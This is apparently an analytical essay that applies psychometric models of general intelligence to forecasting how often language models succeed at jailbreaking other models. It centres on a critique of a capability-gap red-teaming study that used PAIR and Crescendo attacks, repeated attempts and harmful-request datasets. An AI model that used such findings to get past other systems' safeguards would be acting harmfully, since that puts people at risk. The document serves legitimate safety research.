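The arrangement in this example is deliberate, but random arrangements also work if there are enough skills. If twelve tests each draw on a random 500 of 1,000 independent skills, any two tests share about 250 skills and correlate at about 0.5. The first component then accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12 of the variance, or 54%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual figure for people as 40% to 60%. The chance that a given skill appears in all twelve tests is 1 in 4,096, so most such sets of tests would have no skill common to all twelve.

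Thomson's own demonstration was larger and less regular than the first example. He used ten tests and 145 dice, of which 109 belonged to only one test and none to more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's criteria for a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations his arrangement should produce in theory. They differed by only 0.016 on average from those in a table that did contain a general factor. He estimated that telling the two apart would take more than a thousand subjects, far more than most studies of language models have.

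He concluded that the correlations could not show whether general ability exists. A century later, *Measuring mental capacity* still describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

### Skills that help each other

In Thomson's account the tests overlap, but the underlying skills stay independent. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that the skills start out independent and become correlated as they develop, because each helps the others to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism, and they borrowed the mathematics from ecology:

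$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here *x* is the level of a skill, *a* is the speed at which it grows, and *K* is the level it would reach without help. *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount by which skill *j* helps skill *i*. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so a person's final level in one skill depends on the limits for all the others.

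Their main simulation had 16 skills and 1,000 people. They drew every limit independently and set every *M* to 0.05. Solving the equation above for these values gives

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

Each skill thus includes a fifth of the sum of all the limits. That shared part produces a correlation of 0.51 between any two skills, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. A single factor fitted the data well. When the researchers set every *M* to zero, the correlations disappeared.

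The result can hold even when some skills hinder others. In one version, about a fifth of the links were negative, and the positive manifold remained. So a strong general factor is compatible with the trade-offs between abilities that training causes in some language models.

van der Maas and colleagues say that evidence for helpful links should ideally come from experiments. That is hard to arrange with children, but a developer can train two copies of a language model, one with extra programming exercises and one without, and see whether the extra exercises improve its mathematics. Tables of benchmark results can't show this.

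### A narrow passage for many tasks

Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 as a version of Thomson's idea that names the psychological processes tests draw on. Some processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, are used in many kinds of test. Others are specific to one kind of problem, such as verbal or spatial problems. In their theory, no process is necessary for every item on every test, so there is no general ability.

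Their model also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Conway and colleagues give the probability of solving a problem as a product over the domains it involves. In slightly simplified notation,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{l} \sigma\Big(a_l \sum_{m} (\theta_{lm} - b_l)\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the person's level on process *m* in domain *l*, *b* is the difficulty in that domain, and *a* expresses how sharply success depends on ability. Within a domain the levels are added, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains the probabilities are multiplied, so it can't. Somebody with a 90% chance of meeting the spatial demands and a 90% chance of meeting the attention demands solves the problem 81% of the time. If the chance on attention falls to 10%, no amount of spatial ability can raise the total above 10%.

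Many attacks plausibly have several necessary steps, and an attacker who fails at one fails altogether. A general score is a weighted sum, so a model can score high despite a serious weakness. If that weakness affects a necessary step, the score will overestimate the model's chance of success.

Kovacs and Conway report in a conference abstract that data simulated from their theory fit a model with a general factor on top, although they put no general ability into the simulation. In a separate 2019 article, they conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) similarly argue from mutualism that *g* is an index with no causal role, in which case there is no point in looking for it in the genes or the brain. A consumer price index likewise summarises thousands of prices and is useful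 for many purposes, but it doesn't cause those prices to rise.

### Replies from the defenders of *g*

Psychometric *g* seems to depend little on which tests are used to measure it. In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave the same people three batteries of tests, and the three general factors correlated perfectly. *Still just 1 g (2008)* repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has just four puzzle tasks of very similar design. The lowest correlation in those comparisons was 0.77.

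This is strong evidence that any varied set of tests gives much the same general factor. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's account predicts the same result. In the example with a thousand skills, two tests correlate at about 0.5 whether they come from the same battery or from different ones. Spearman's correction then puts the correlation between the two batteries' factors at 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5), which is 1. The Cattell exception also matters for language models, because a general score taken from one kind of question may partly measure skill at that kind of question.

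Other critics cite facts that random overlap explains badly, and van der Maas and colleagues summarise three that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should use few of the elements. Some tests with little obvious connection, such as searching a picture and searching one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Spearman's own data include an example of the first problem, an estimated correlation of 0.94 between telling two musical tones apart and general intelligence. If tests sample elements at random, the square of that correlation is the share of all elements that the test uses, so a child would need nearly 90% of the mind's elements to compare two notes.

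These objections damage the anonymous dice model more than process overlap theory, which does not sample at random. They are not evidence against mutualism, which doesn't rely on overlapping tests. The defenders' account of *g* also has a gap. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and several other things as its physical basis, but van der Maas and colleagues note that none is generally accepted as its single cause.

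Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson never had a rival theory. If two tests draw shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements at random, their expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Spearman's model gives the same correlation when the tests' loadings on the general factor are √*p*₁ and √*p*₂. Tredoux concludes that the elements are general ability divided into parts, and that Thomson had assumed the general factor he attributed to chance.

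He is right about the algebra, and right that Thomson's shares act as loadings. But if the pieces can vary separately, a person or a model can have many of the pieces that ordinary tests use and few of those that a new task needs, which couldn't happen with one undivided ability.

### When prediction needs a cause

A score can predict well without corresponding to any cause. Conway and colleagues deny that *g* is a mental ability, but they accept that it predicts school results, income, health and lifespan. Such predictions only require new cases to resemble the old ones. Shoe size will predict reading ability for new pupils at the same school, because older children have bigger feet and read better. It stops working among adults, because age no longer links the two.

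The example with ten skills shows how a general score can fail in the same way. If a sixth benchmark uses eight of the ten skills, its correlation with the general score is 8/√(8 × 10), or 0.89. If an attack test also uses eight skills, but only four of them are among the ten, the correlation falls to 4/√(8 × 10), or 0.45. Nobody could predict that drop from the table of benchmark results. If one ability lay behind all performance, the attack test would depend on it too, and 0.89 would be a reasonable first guess. It would still be only a guess, since Spearman's estimated loadings ranged from 0.99 for classics to 0.44 for comparing weights.

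Forecasts based on older models can also fail for new kinds of model. Suppose a developer improves only skills 1 and 2. Four of the five tests then improve, so the general score rises, but the score on an attack test that uses neither skill doesn't change. The forecast would wrongly predict more successful attacks. The same general score can also mean different things in differently trained models, a problem known as a lack of measurement invariance.

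If the general factor in language models has a common cause, that cause must differ between models, because a feature that every model has can't explain why some do better than others. This makes it hard to accept Krakauer's suggestion that the factor would be closer to a real mechanism if it came from the architecture and training objective that the models share. Krakauer also suggests that it would be closer to a mere statistic if it came from shared training text or from later models being better. The obvious candidate for a cause that differs between models is scale. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge and expertise.

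If scale mainly helps models absorb what their training covers, a bigger model will be better at attacks that resemble its training, but not necessarily at others. The general factor may therefore reflect a real common cause that doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) would drop the idea of an underlying trait and define a model's generality by its performance across a distribution of tasks. They warn against fixed test sets with the example of an engineer who optimises a robot for handball and badminton, but the robot then fails at polo. They also object to relying on averages, because two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other only on trivial ones.

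Their definition works for scoring models, but forecasting is still difficult because the average predicts performance on a new task only if that task comes from the same distribution as the tasks averaged. Researchers have to test whether persuading a bank clerk belongs with coding and science questions.

### What happened to the best-known prediction

Industrial psychologists have the longest experience of using a general score to predict practical success. Their best-known estimate comes from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who reviewed 85 years of research on hiring in 1998 and found a correlation of 0.51 between tests of general mental ability and job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31.

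Most of the argument is about a correction for range restriction. An employer can observe job performance only among people who got the job, and if the employer hired them partly for their test scores, their scores will vary less than those of all the applicants. This weakens the correlation even if the test works equally well for everybody. If *r* is the correlation in the full group, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group, the correlation in the narrower group is

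$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

The formula assumes that performance rises with the score along the same straight line in both groups, with the same scatter around it. Narrowing the range of scores reduces the variation that the score explains and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the full correlation from the one they observed among employees.

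Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had made this correction too freely. Many of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had usually hired without using that test, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. The reviewers had nevertheless corrected these studies as if selection had greatly narrowed the range of scores. Without that correction, the estimate is much lower.

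The corrected correlation can depend heavily on the assumed spread of scores. Raising it from 0.31 to 0.51 by this correction alone requires assuming that the employees' scores had only 55% of the applicants' spread. Assuming nearly equal spreads leaves 0.31 almost unchanged. The estimate was revised because it had relied on a spread that nobody had measured in most of the studies, not because general ability has become less useful at work. Before correcting a correlation between capability scores and attack success in this way, researchers should measure the spread of scores in both groups.

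### Choosing between similar models

Range restriction can weaken a correlation when the people or models being compared are too alike. Spearman gave this as one reason why tests at Columbia University showed almost no relation with students' marks, since students are a selected group, more alike in intelligence than schoolchildren are. He thought the hurried testing mattered more. Comparisons between the most capable language models have the same problem. A study may include everything from small models that run on a laptop to the strongest systems available, while a government or a company usually wants to compare a few models near the top.

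As an illustration, suppose that general scores and attack success correlate at 0.88 across a wide range of models, and that the scores of the models somebody wants to compare have only 30% of the original spread. On an index where all the models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the narrower group would have one of 3. The correlation in that group is

$$r' = \frac{0.3 \times 0.88}{\sqrt{1 - 0.88^2 + 0.3^2 \times 0.88^2}} \approx 0.49$$

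The score now explains 24% of the variance in attack success, down from 77%, although the relation between score and attack success has not changed.

Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the chance of ranking two models correctly. Pick two models at random and predict that the one with the higher general score will also be the more successful attacker. If scores and attack success jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two variables), the prediction is right with probability

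$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. The formula gives 50% for a correlation of 0, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 100% for a correlation of 1. For 0.88 it gives about 84%. For 0.49 it gives about 66%. So in this illustration, a score that orders five pairs in six correctly across all models gets only two in three right among similar ones.

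By the same formula, an employer in the hiring dispute would pick the better of two random applicants 67% of the time if the correlation were 0.51, and 60% of the time if it were 0.31.

These are averages over all possible pairs, and the chance for a particular pair depends on the gap between the two scores. In the same illustration, with a correlation of 0.88 in the full group, two models one standard deviation apart come in the expected order about 90% of the time, and two models 0.3 standard deviations apart do so 65% of the time. For two models with the same score, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, the chance is 50% however strong the correlation is.

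Real attack data will depart from these assumptions. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line fits poorly near those limits unless researchers first convert the rates to logits. The 66% figure is also only approximate for the strongest models, because they form the upper tail of a distribution, and a tail isn't bell-shaped. General ability might also matter less among the strongest models, as Spearman suggested *g* does among the ablest people, but *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* reports little support for his idea in children. Researchers who find a lower correlation among the best models should check for range restriction before concluding that general ability has stopped mattering.

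### What specific abilities add

The strongest evidence against measuring specific abilities comes from the United States Air Force. In 1994 Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout published a study of recruits in seven jobs, subtitled "Not Much More Than *g*". They used the first principal component of the enlistment tests as the measure of *g* and the remaining components as measures of specific abilities and knowledge. The first component was the best predictor of how well recruits performed samples of their work, and adding the others raised the correlation by only about 0.02. Three years earlier, Ree and Earles had found much the same for success in training.

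This is a result about incremental validity, and it sounds more discouraging than it is. Suppose that *g* correlates with performance at 0.5, and that a specific ability unrelated to *g* correlates with it at 0.15. The correlation for the two predictors together is

$$R = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.52$$

so the specific ability adds just 0.02. Now compare people whose *g* scores have 30% of the original spread but who differ as much as ever in the specific ability. The contribution of *g* shrinks to 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.15. Among these people the specific ability is exactly as useful as *g*. A measure that looks negligible in a mixed group can therefore matter a good deal when the general scores are close together.

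The Air Force method also favours *g* in two ways. First, it assigns as much variance as possible to the first component and only the remainder to the specific components. If verbal skill helps with a job, for example, the part of it that correlates with other skills counts as *g*. Second, it compares *g* only with abilities that the written enlistment tests measured, so it can't show whether charm or patience would have improved the prediction. Benchmarks of coding and mathematics likewise can't show whether skill at manipulation would improve a prediction.

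Other psychologists put more weight on specific abilities. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities (2004)* places general intelligence at the top of the hierarchy of abilities but adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. An article in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, treats *g* as a large part, but not all, of measured intelligence. Both positions are compatible with the Air Force results. How much a specific ability adds depends on the outcome, on how much the people differ in *g*, and on whether anyone has measured the ability properly.

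Zhu's small gain from using extra factors for language models resembles the Air Force result. A measure of persuasion or exploit writing might still add more than that to a forecast of attacks. To find out, researchers would need to compare models that have similar general scores but differ in the specific skill, and measure that skill separately from the attacks they want to predict. Otherwise they would only show that success at some attacks predicts success at others.

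## The capability-gap curve for models attacking models

In the most direct attempt to predict attack success from a general capability score, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another. Their paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. People have done much of this work on language models, and the researchers wanted to know what happens when the targets become more capable than their testers. They proposed a curve that predicts the attack success rate from the capability gap between attacker and target.

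The paper's original title was *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The February 2026 revision replaced "laws" with "trends", which describes the evidence better.

### The experiment

The study covers more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The first version used two attack methods, PAIR and Crescendo, and the revision uses four. An attacker had about 25 attempts at each request, and only its best attempt counted. Each model's capability score was its result on MMLU-Pro.

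The researchers removed the attackers' refusals first, so a low success rate should reflect a lack of skill.

The six hundred pairs reuse the same models. Each attacker faces up to 29 targets, and those results all depend on that attacker's strengths and weaknesses. The sample size for testing whether more capable models are better attackers is therefore 22, the number of attackers, or smaller if some of them are closely related.

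An attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts as much as on the choice of attacker and target. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 14% of the time with five attempts and 53% of the time with 25. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the increase will usually be smaller.

Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that an attack's success rate rose smoothly with its computing power, even against models trained to resist attacks. They did not test the capability-gap curve, but their result suggests that a curve fitted to about 25 attempts will underestimate the success rate of an attacker who can make thousands.

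Success rates measured on fifty requests also have sampling error. The standard error is 7 percentage points for a rate near 50% and about 4 for one near 10%. These figures optimistically assume that the requests are a random sample of all the requests an attacker might care about.

### From two scores to a success rate

Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success over all targets rises roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any single target, success follows an S-shaped curve. Both can be true because an average of several S-curves can be nearly straight.

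Suppose five targets are evenly spaced in capability and five attackers have the same levels. With a fairly steep curve, the attackers might succeed against the middle target 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97% of the time. The same curve shifts left for weaker targets and right for stronger ones. Averaged over all five targets, the attackers' success rates are 14%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 86%, which is close to a straight line. The line's position depends on which targets are in the study, so adding a few very strong ones would lower every attacker's average even though no attacker had become worse.

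To derive the curve, start with each model's odds on MMLU-Pro, meaning its number of right answers for every wrong one. A model that gets 80% right has odds of 4. Let *A* be the attacker's share of right answers, *T* the target's share, and *p* the attack success rate. The curve assumes that the odds of a successful attack depend on the ratio of the two models' odds, raised to some power *k* and multiplied by a constant *B*:

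$$\frac{p}{1-p} = B\left(\frac{A/(1-A)}{T/(1-T)}\right)^{k}$$

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and each of the odds into a logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = k\,\big[\text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(T)\big] + b, \qquad b = \ln B$$

The expression in square brackets is the capability gap. The slope *k* determines how quickly success changes as the gap widens. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero, so the intercept *b* alone determines how often the attacker succeeds. If *b* is also zero, the attacker succeeds half the time.

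The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so if an attacker fails on all 50 requests, the researcher has to replace the zero before fitting a line. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts gives a logit of −4.6, while replacing the zero with 0.1% gives −6.9. When many pairs end in complete failure, this choice can noticeably change the slope.

The formula closely resembles the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the target model in place of the benchmark. Researchers have also proposed gap curves for AI oversight, in which one model supervises another.

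Against a single target, *T* is a constant, so it only shifts the curve sideways. A good fit to that target's results therefore shows that the attacker's score matters, but doesn't show that the target's does. Even if one score can meaningfully be subtracted from the other, the gap is useful for a new target only if different targets have about the same *k* and *b*.

### The published forecast

For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues use *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, and an attacker that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Its logit is 2.175. Against an equally capable target the gap is zero, so the predicted success rate is

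$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.79}} \approx 0.31$$

A target that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.944, which makes the gap −0.769:

$$\text{logit}(p) = 1.73 \times (-0.769) - 0.79 \approx -2.12, \qquad p \approx 0.11$$

An improvement of about five percentage points in the target thus cuts the attacker's success from 31% to 11%.

The score of 0.898 matches the MMLU paper's estimate that human experts would answer 89.8% of that benchmark's questions correctly. If the attacker is meant to be a human expert, the figure is probably too high, since MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, its predecessor. By the same curve, an expert who scored 0.80 on MMLU-Pro would succeed against the 0.95 target only 3% of the time. It is also doubtful that the curve applies to human attackers, because the researchers fitted it to attacks by language models.

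The target's score matters just as much, and changing only the prompt's wording can shift that score by about 2 points. The forecast would be 18% if the target scored 0.93 instead of 0.95, and less than 5% if it scored 0.97.

kotekjedi's *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, the README file for the study's code, forecasts that red-teaming by a fixed attacker, such as a human, will "inevitably" become less effective as targets improve. This follows from the equation whenever *k* is positive. If the attacker stays the same and the target's score rises, the gap must shrink and the predicted success rate must fall. The experiment can show how fast success fell across the targets tested. It can't show that future targets will continue along the same curve.

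The curve favours whichever side is improving faster, not defenders in general. If a target stays in use while attackers improve, it becomes easier to attack. With the published numbers, an attacker scoring 0.95 would succeed 63% of the time against a target scoring 0.898. If the best attackers and the best targets improve equally fast, the gap between them stays at zero and the predicted success rate doesn't change.

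### Two values for the intercept

The forecast's intercept of −0.79 does not match the paper's table of fits for individual targets, where the median intercept is about +1.2 without four unusually robust targets. With an intercept of +1.2, an attacker would succeed against an equally capable target 77% of the time instead of 31%.

The following predictions are for the same 0.898 attacker, with *k* at 1.73 in both columns:

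| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success with *b* = −0.79 | Success with *b* = +1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 93% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 15% |

With the higher intercept, the attacker still succeeds almost half the time against the 0.95 target. Its success rate would not fall to 11% until the target scored about 0.984, missing only about 200 of the 12,032 questions. Differences that small are hard to measure, so much of the predicted decline would fall in a range where MMLU-Pro is close to useless.

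Including the robust targets does not plausibly explain the difference. Of the 27 targets in the table, 23 are ordinary. If those had an average intercept of 1.2, the other four would have to average about −12 for the overall average to be −0.79. At an intercept of −12, an attacker would succeed about once in 200,000 attempts against an equally capable target, which is too rare to measure with 50 requests.

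The extra attack methods don't explain the forecast's lower figure of 31% either. The fits in the table use only two of the four methods. If those two succeed 77% of the time against an equally capable model and the other two never succeed, the average over all four is still 38%. Counting a request as a success if any method worked could only raise that rate.

The difference remains unexplained. One guess is that attempts were counted differently, which could produce a difference of this size. Four independent tries that each succeed 31% of the time would succeed at least once 77% of the time. Another guess is that the forecast rests mainly on newer targets with better safeguards. The revised version contains both intercepts, and kotekjedi's README has instructions for running the attacks and the benchmarks but mentions no script for fitting the curve or making the forecast.

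Until somebody explains it, the 31% and 11% figures are poor estimates of how often real attacks would succeed. The prediction that success falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker is much more reliable, because it depends on the sign of the slope and not on the intercept.

### How well the curve fits

Panfilov and colleagues give the correlation between attackers' capability and their success as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. For one attack method alone, it is 0.67.

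With 22 independent attackers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.88, and about 0.35 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.67. The correlation could therefore be very strong for some methods and rather weak for others.

The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who expects a particular kind of attack. Averaging over methods cancels out many of their peculiarities, so the average is easier to predict than the results of a single method. If four methods each correlated with capability at 0.67, and with one another at 0.5, their average would correlate with capability at 0.85. A high correlation for the average is good evidence that general capability helps attackers, but it doesn't show that capability is a good predictor of how well each method works.

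With a correlation of 0.67, the more capable of two randomly chosen attackers would be more successful about 73% of the time. This would fall to about 58% if the attackers had only 30% of the original spread in capability.

The curves have a mean R² of 0.64, so the standard deviation of their errors is about √0.36, or 60%, of the standard deviation in the data. If attackers' success rates against a target had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the curve would typically miss by about 15 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a weak attacker from a strong one, but not a 40% success rate from a 50% one.

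The fit is worse when the targets are recent reasoning models. On the probability scale, where errors are measured in percentage points, R² is only about 0.3 to 0.5.

How good a fit looks can depend on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Success rates of 1% and 3% are 1.1 apart in logits, while rates of 40% and 60% are only 0.8 apart. A curve can therefore fit well in logits by getting the order of very small rates right, and still make large errors in the middle of the range. People deciding whether a model is safe to release care about the percentages, so the probability scale is more useful to them.

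A curve with an R² of 0.3 can still have small errors, however. If nearly all attackers fail against a very capable target, success rates vary little, and even a curve that misses by a few points can have a low R². The results may also be quite noisy. With success rates near 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points between attackers, sampling error from 50 requests would make up about 18% of the variance, which is still much less than the 50% to 70% that the curves leave unexplained.

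So some attackers are probably better or worse against these targets than their MMLU-Pro scores imply, for reasons other than chance. They may differ in a specific ability. Panfilov and colleagues found that scores on social-science questions correlate with attack success. Some attackers could also do unusually well against targets that resemble them. Part of the remaining difference may be error in MMLU-Pro as a measure of general capability. Success rates and total scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

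### Four targets that resisted

Four of the targets were much more robust than expected from the others' results. Two targets with the same capability score can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to attack, which is a bigger problem for the curve than scatter among the attackers.

If a target's intercept were 3 lower than the typical +1.2, an equally capable attacker would succeed against it 14% of the time instead of 77%. An attacker that scored 0.70 on MMLU-Pro would have to improve to about 0.93 to do as well against this more robust target as it does against a typical target of the same capability.

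The obvious explanation is safety training, which can make a model better at refusing harmful requests without improving its answers to exam questions. Robustness can therefore rise while capability stays the same. A developer could also release a very capable model with weak safeguards, and the curve would then underestimate how easy that model is to attack.

Leaving out the four robust targets gives a fair description of the ordinary ones, but it makes the curve less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new model will be ordinary or robust. The four are about one in seven of the 29 targets, and the share of robust models could be much higher in the future if developers adopt whatever protected these four. Better safeguards, rather than greater general capability, would then make attack success fall faster than the curve predicts.

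Howe and colleagues also found that the balance between attack and defence depends on training as well as size. In their experiments, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from extra training against attacks. They think larger models trained this way might still give defenders the advantage in the long run. The gap between two general scores does not account for such differences in training.

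### Different requests and equal attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used a second dataset, ClearHarm, whose requests are meant to be unambiguously harmful. This is a useful check because many harmful requests are borderline, and a target may answer those because they could have a legitimate purpose, even when the attacker has little skill. Clearer requests should lower success rates for all attackers, which would lower the intercept even if the slope stays the same.

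A second set of requests can show whether the pattern depends on the first 50, but not whether it depends on the attackers, the targets or the use of MMLU-Pro, which are the same in both cases.

The most informative new test would run two strong attackers with equal general scores, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, against the same targets. The curve predicts the same success rate for both, so any real difference must come from something the score does not measure.

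Such a test would need more requests than the original study had. With 50 requests, a difference between success rates of 30% and 50% is only about twice its standard error. With 200, it would be more than four times its standard error, and a difference of 10 percentage points would start to be detectable. The researchers would also have to remove both attackers' refusals equally well and allow both the same number of attempts, since an imbalance in either could create a difference unrelated to skill.

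## Whether one capability score can be subtracted from another

The capability-gap curve converts two MMLU-Pro scores to logits, subtracts the target's from the attacker's, and predicts the same success rate for every pair of models with the same difference. The prediction is only accurate if a given difference gives the attacker the same advantage wherever on the scale the two models are. This is true in two well-known statistical models, and both look very much like the gap curve.

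### Exams and contests

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, describes an exam. The chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. All questions have the same slope, whereas the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark its own. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains why this matters. If we divide one test-taker's odds of a right answer by another's, the difficulty cancels out:

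$$\frac{\text{odds}_i}{\text{odds}_k} = e^{\theta_i - \theta_k}$$

If one test-taker scores 1 higher than another, their odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times as high on every question, easy or hard. Any set of questions should therefore give the same difference between the two, apart from sampling error. *Objectivity*, a text in the Rasch tradition, requires more generally that the amount and meaning of a measure not depend on the particular instrument used.

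The Bradley–Terry model (1952) describes a contest. It replaces the question with an opponent, so that the chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Chess ratings can be subtracted from one another because a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether the two are beginners or masters.

When questions have unequal slopes, the same difference in ability changes the log-odds of a correct answer more on some questions than on others. The order of the test-takers stays the same, but, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the unit depends on the question. The two anchor models' results imply that ten points on the Epoch index correspond to about 2.2 logits on the school competition problems and about 1.7 on FrontierMath. The figure could be different again for attack success, and it could vary from target to target.

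### What the gap curve needs

An attack resembles a chess game in which one side always plays white, and the intercept in the gap curve represents the advantage or disadvantage of being the attacker. But chess ratings come from chess games, while both scores in the gap curve come from an exam that contains no attacks. The curve therefore works only if a single ability accounts for the results, attack and defence both draw on that ability, and outcomes are transitive. A given score must also mean the same level of ability in every group of models, and the units must be worth the same across the scale and in both roles.

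The last of these is the most doubtful. A chess player uses much the same skill with either colour, but a language model's resistance to attack depends partly on safety training, as the four unusually robust targets suggest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook, treats robustness as a separate trait from ordinary ability. The two are only weakly correlated in its plots, but the data are simulated, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation in real models. Evidence from real systems is mixed. Howe and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models resisted human attackers better, though it covered only three sizes. They also cite superhuman game-playing systems that remain vulnerable to attack.

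Subtraction could make sense even if attack and defence are different abilities. The Rasch model, for example, subtracts a question's difficulty from a test-taker's ability. Researchers could similarly use attack results to estimate each attacker's attack strength and each target's defence strength in the same units, but they couldn't use one exam score for both.

Transitivity means that if model A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Here "beats" could mean that A succeeds against B more often than B succeeds against A. Specialised models can break this rule, as in rock, paper, scissors. If A's persuasive style works on B, B's works on C and C's works on A, no single score per model can rank the three. An average over all targets would not show this cycle.

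Measurement invariance is harder to see but easier to define. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition. Let *X* be the test result, ξ the true level of the trait, and *g* a group. The test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where *F* is the distribution of results. Once we know somebody's true level, learning which group they belong to should not change what result we expect. Sühr and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for comparing groups.

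Comparisons between language models have the same problem as comparisons between people and models. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a plain average gives law nearly six times the weight. A developer whose models are good at law will get higher scores than one whose models are equally good at chemistry, with no obvious difference in how well the models attack. Researchers have done little to check for such problems. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), nobody seems to have systematically tested language-model benchmarks for invariance, even across translations of the same questions.

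The success rate needs to be comparable across targets too. In most studies an automated judge decides whether an attack worked, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens if its errors differ between targets. Let α be the true success rate. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

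where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. That difference is 0.57 logits. With the published slope of 1.73, it is as large as the effect of raising a target's MMLU-Pro score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

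Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study whose judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In a gap curve, such a mistake would make the target look more vulnerable than it is.

### What a separate curve for each target can test

Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to each target separately. Write *C* for a model's capability score in logits. For attacker *i* and target *j*, the curve is

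$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = k_j\,(C_i - C_j) + b_j = k_j\,C_i + (b_j - k_j\,C_j)$$

Within one target's results, everything in the last bracket is constant. The target's capability score affects neither the best-fitting slope nor the best-fitting value of that constant. If someone entered a wrong score for the target, the fitted intercept would change by exactly enough to cancel the mistake.

A target with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.80 might have a curve with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of 1.2. If its score had been 0.50 and the attack results the same, the intercept would have been −1.2, but each attacker's predicted success rate and the curve's R² would not have changed. The curves' mean R² of 0.64 would therefore be just as high if the researchers had assigned the targets' scores at random.

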